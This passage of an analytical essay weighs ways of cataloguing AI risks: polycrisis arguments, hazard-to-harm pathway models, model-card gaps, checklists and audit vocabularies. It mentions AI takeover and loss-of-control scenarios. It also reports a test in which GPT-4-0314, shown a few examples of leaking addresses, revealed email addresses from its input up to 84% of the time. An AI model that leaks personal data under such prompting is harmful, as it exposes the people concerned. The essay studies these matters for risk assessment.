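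Bales's first two claims are plausible, and the pandemic is good evidence that one crisis can make others harder to handle. The third claim is much more speculative. He suggests that a polycrisis could lead to extreme concentration of power, to a society run by competing AI systems that nobody can steer, or to a takeover that a healthier society would have stopped. He aims only to show that this claim is plausible enough to investigate.

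He also deliberately leaves out good outcomes. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents worse harms. An estimate of the probability of a polycrisis would have to include such effects.

The argument also appears to depend on governments being both too weak to respond and strong enough to dominate everyone. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then used AI to control the population. This removes the contradiction, but the argument then requires more events to occur.

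Bales suggests limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate. This practical advice doesn't depend on the most speculative steps in his argument. A list of AI risks would not normally include society's ability to cooperate, because it isn't a risk, but if Bales is right, protecting it would reduce many of the risks on the list.

### From a hazard to a harm, step by step

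Recording every interaction between risks would be hard. Slattery and colleagues' 24 subdomains form 276 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. A pathway model is more selective, tracing how one hazard could lead to an event and then to harm so that people can look for places to interrupt the process.

Chin has drawn such pathways for six catastrophic risks, including these four.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
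|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | A model with abilities that are useful for such weapons | Someone releases a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | AI displaces human workers | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental damage | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
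| War | Unstable relations between countries | Almost anything | International conflict |

In a more detailed version of the first pathway, a developer releases a tool for designing biological agents, and an attacker uses it to design an agent, then produces and releases that agent. Developers could limit what the tool can do, and health services could prepare to contain the disease. A list with the entry "biological weapons" would not show that these measures act on different steps.

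Some invented numbers show why the steps are useful. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the tool, then a 10% chance of producing the agent, and then a 50% chance of releasing it successfully, the chance of an attack is 1%. A measure that halves any one of these chances halves the total, so the government can choose the cheapest such measure. Halving all three chances reduces the total to 0.125%.

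But suppose the attacker could also succeed by a different route, which doesn't need the tool and has its own 1% chance of success. Even perfect control of the tool would leave that 1% in place. This seriously limits Chin's models, because each follows only one example scenario. They also include no probabilities or severities, as Chin acknowledges, so they can't show which risk deserves the most money.

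Some pathways are also more informative than others. The one for sudden loss of control relies on a fictional story, and the one for war, in which "any event" could be the trigger, gives diplomats little idea what to watch for. The one for data centres is more informative, because people can already measure the energy they use and choose cleaner sources.

Chin also notes that the risks can combine. For example, an AI race might help an authoritarian regime emerge, which might then launch a cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. Separate diagrams of the race and the cyberattack would not show how one led to the other.

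### What a list does well

A strong argument for a single list is that it reminds people of risks they might forget. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the model cards on Hugging Face, which are documents that describe a model's uses and limits. In July 2024, 64,116 cards had a section about risks, but about 85% of these sections contained nothing of substance, including 52,983 that were the blank template.

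Developers who did write about risks missed important ones. In a database of 869 incidents, compiled mostly from news reports, malicious use accounted for over 22%. It made up only 4% of the risks that developers mentioned and 17% of those in an earlier version of Slattery and colleagues' repository. Researchers paid far more attention than developers to social and environmental harms, which journalists may miss because they develop slowly. A list that combined all three sources would show each group what it tends to overlook.

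This argument is largely right, but a checklist's benefit depends on someone using it and checking the answers. Surgeons have a similar checklist from the World Health Organization for use before, during and after operations. In a 2009 study in eight hospitals, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the checklist was introduced. But a 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall, and the blank model cards also suggest that people can ignore a prompt.

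Lawyers have a different reason to want a list. A law that names particular risks is narrower, which makes it easier to follow and enforce. But a list limited to what a court can check is a poor guide to the full range of risks that matter.

A checklist should be long, because an extra entry takes only a moment to consider and may catch something important, but a legal list should be short and precise, because each extra entry may lead to months of work or a fine for a company.

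The best argument for a ranking is that governments have limited budgets. If ministers refuse to rank the risks, their spending will still favour some over others. An explicit ranking at least lets the public see the choice and object to it.

That is true, but the government needs to rank measures, not risks. Suppose $10 million could either halve the harm from A, preventing 4.5 units a year, or reduce the harm from B by a twentieth, preventing 2.5. The government should start with A, although B is the larger risk. If a second $10 million would prevent only another half a unit of harm from A, it should go to B. Cox makes the related point that the categories in a risk matrix can't be the basis for dividing resources effectively.

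The best order also depends on who is using the list. In the post *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein suggests four questions for anyone choosing a risk to work on: how likely it is, how severe it would be, whether it would make later risks harder to handle, and whether the person has unusual skills or resources to deal with it. A virologist and a labour economist could agree on the first three answers and still be right to work on different risks. Sohl-Dickstein expects better results if different groups work on different risks.

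### One vocabulary for many lists

The remaining argument for a single list is that dozens of competing ones cause confusion. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm Eticas, point out that when auditors use different taxonomies, regulators can't easily compare the audits, and clients can't tell what an audit has missed.

One proposal is a shared vocabulary of 70 specific risks, linked to 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. For example, a chatbot that reveals someone's email address belongs under "PII (personally identifiable information) leakage". The vocabulary matches that entry to related entries in seven other frameworks, so an auditor could test for it once and use the result in several reports.

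This would be an improvement, and the strongest form of standardisation available. But a shared vocabulary doesn't require everyone to use one list. A library can give each book one catalogue number and still print separate lists for children, historians and people who want large type. The Eticas taxonomy already works a little like this, because auditors can select the risks they can assess before a system goes into use. It isn't presented as the only correct way to organise AI risks.

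Eticas, which sells audits, has published only 32 of the 70 entries in its list. It keeps most of its tests and thresholds private, so two auditors could use the same name for a risk and give the same system different grades.

### The objection that catalogues don't measure anything

Galdon Clavell and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies to a set of lists as much as to a single one. They argue that almost all taxonomies only name the risks, and that the hard part is testing a real system and deciding how bad the result is. The same objection applies to the eight-cell grid, which can't show whether a particular hospital's triage tool is safe.

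They show the missing steps with published test results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's input and then tried to make the model reveal them.

| What the model saw first | How often it revealed the address | Severity on a scale of 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0% | 1 |
| One example of a model revealing an address | 51% | 4 |
| Three such examples | 84% | 5 |

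The 45% average hides the most useful finding, that the model's protection worked until someone applied slight pressure. The grade is therefore based on the worst result, and the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

The example shows that measuring a risk can tell us much more than naming it. But like the data on triage tools, these measurements are of a hazard rather than harm, because the risk to real people also depends on how often attackers try this and what they do with an address. The severity scores also involve judgement. Eticas gives the worst score when a model reveals information from a user's input at least 60% of the time, but lowers that threshold to 30% for personal data memorised in training, because the people concerned don't know that the model has it.

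Tests of a single model also miss most systemic effects, such as those that arise when many banks depend on the same model. Someone has to name a risk before anyone can design a test for it, so a catalogue can be a necessary first step even if it measures nothing.

### No list at all, or no one list for everything?

Lists of AI risks help developers remember risks they would otherwise miss, and help courts decide whether a company has done its duty. But no single list serves every purpose. A checklist works best when it is long and unranked, a legal list when it is short and precise, and a spending plan when it ranks measures by what they would achieve.

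An organisation can still keep all its information in one register, with a row for each risk and columns for likelihood, severity, start date, lead time, source and the people able to act. A fraud team could sort it by likelihood and see A first. A health ministry could sort it by expected harm and see B first. A research agency could sort it by the date when work has to begin and see that the countermeasure to C is already a year late. The register would also need links between rows, so that anyone who looked up power cuts would find hospital failures too.

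Such a register takes time to build and update, and many of its columns would contain guesses. A small charity that wants to know whether its new chatbot is safe may do better with a list of ten well-chosen questions.
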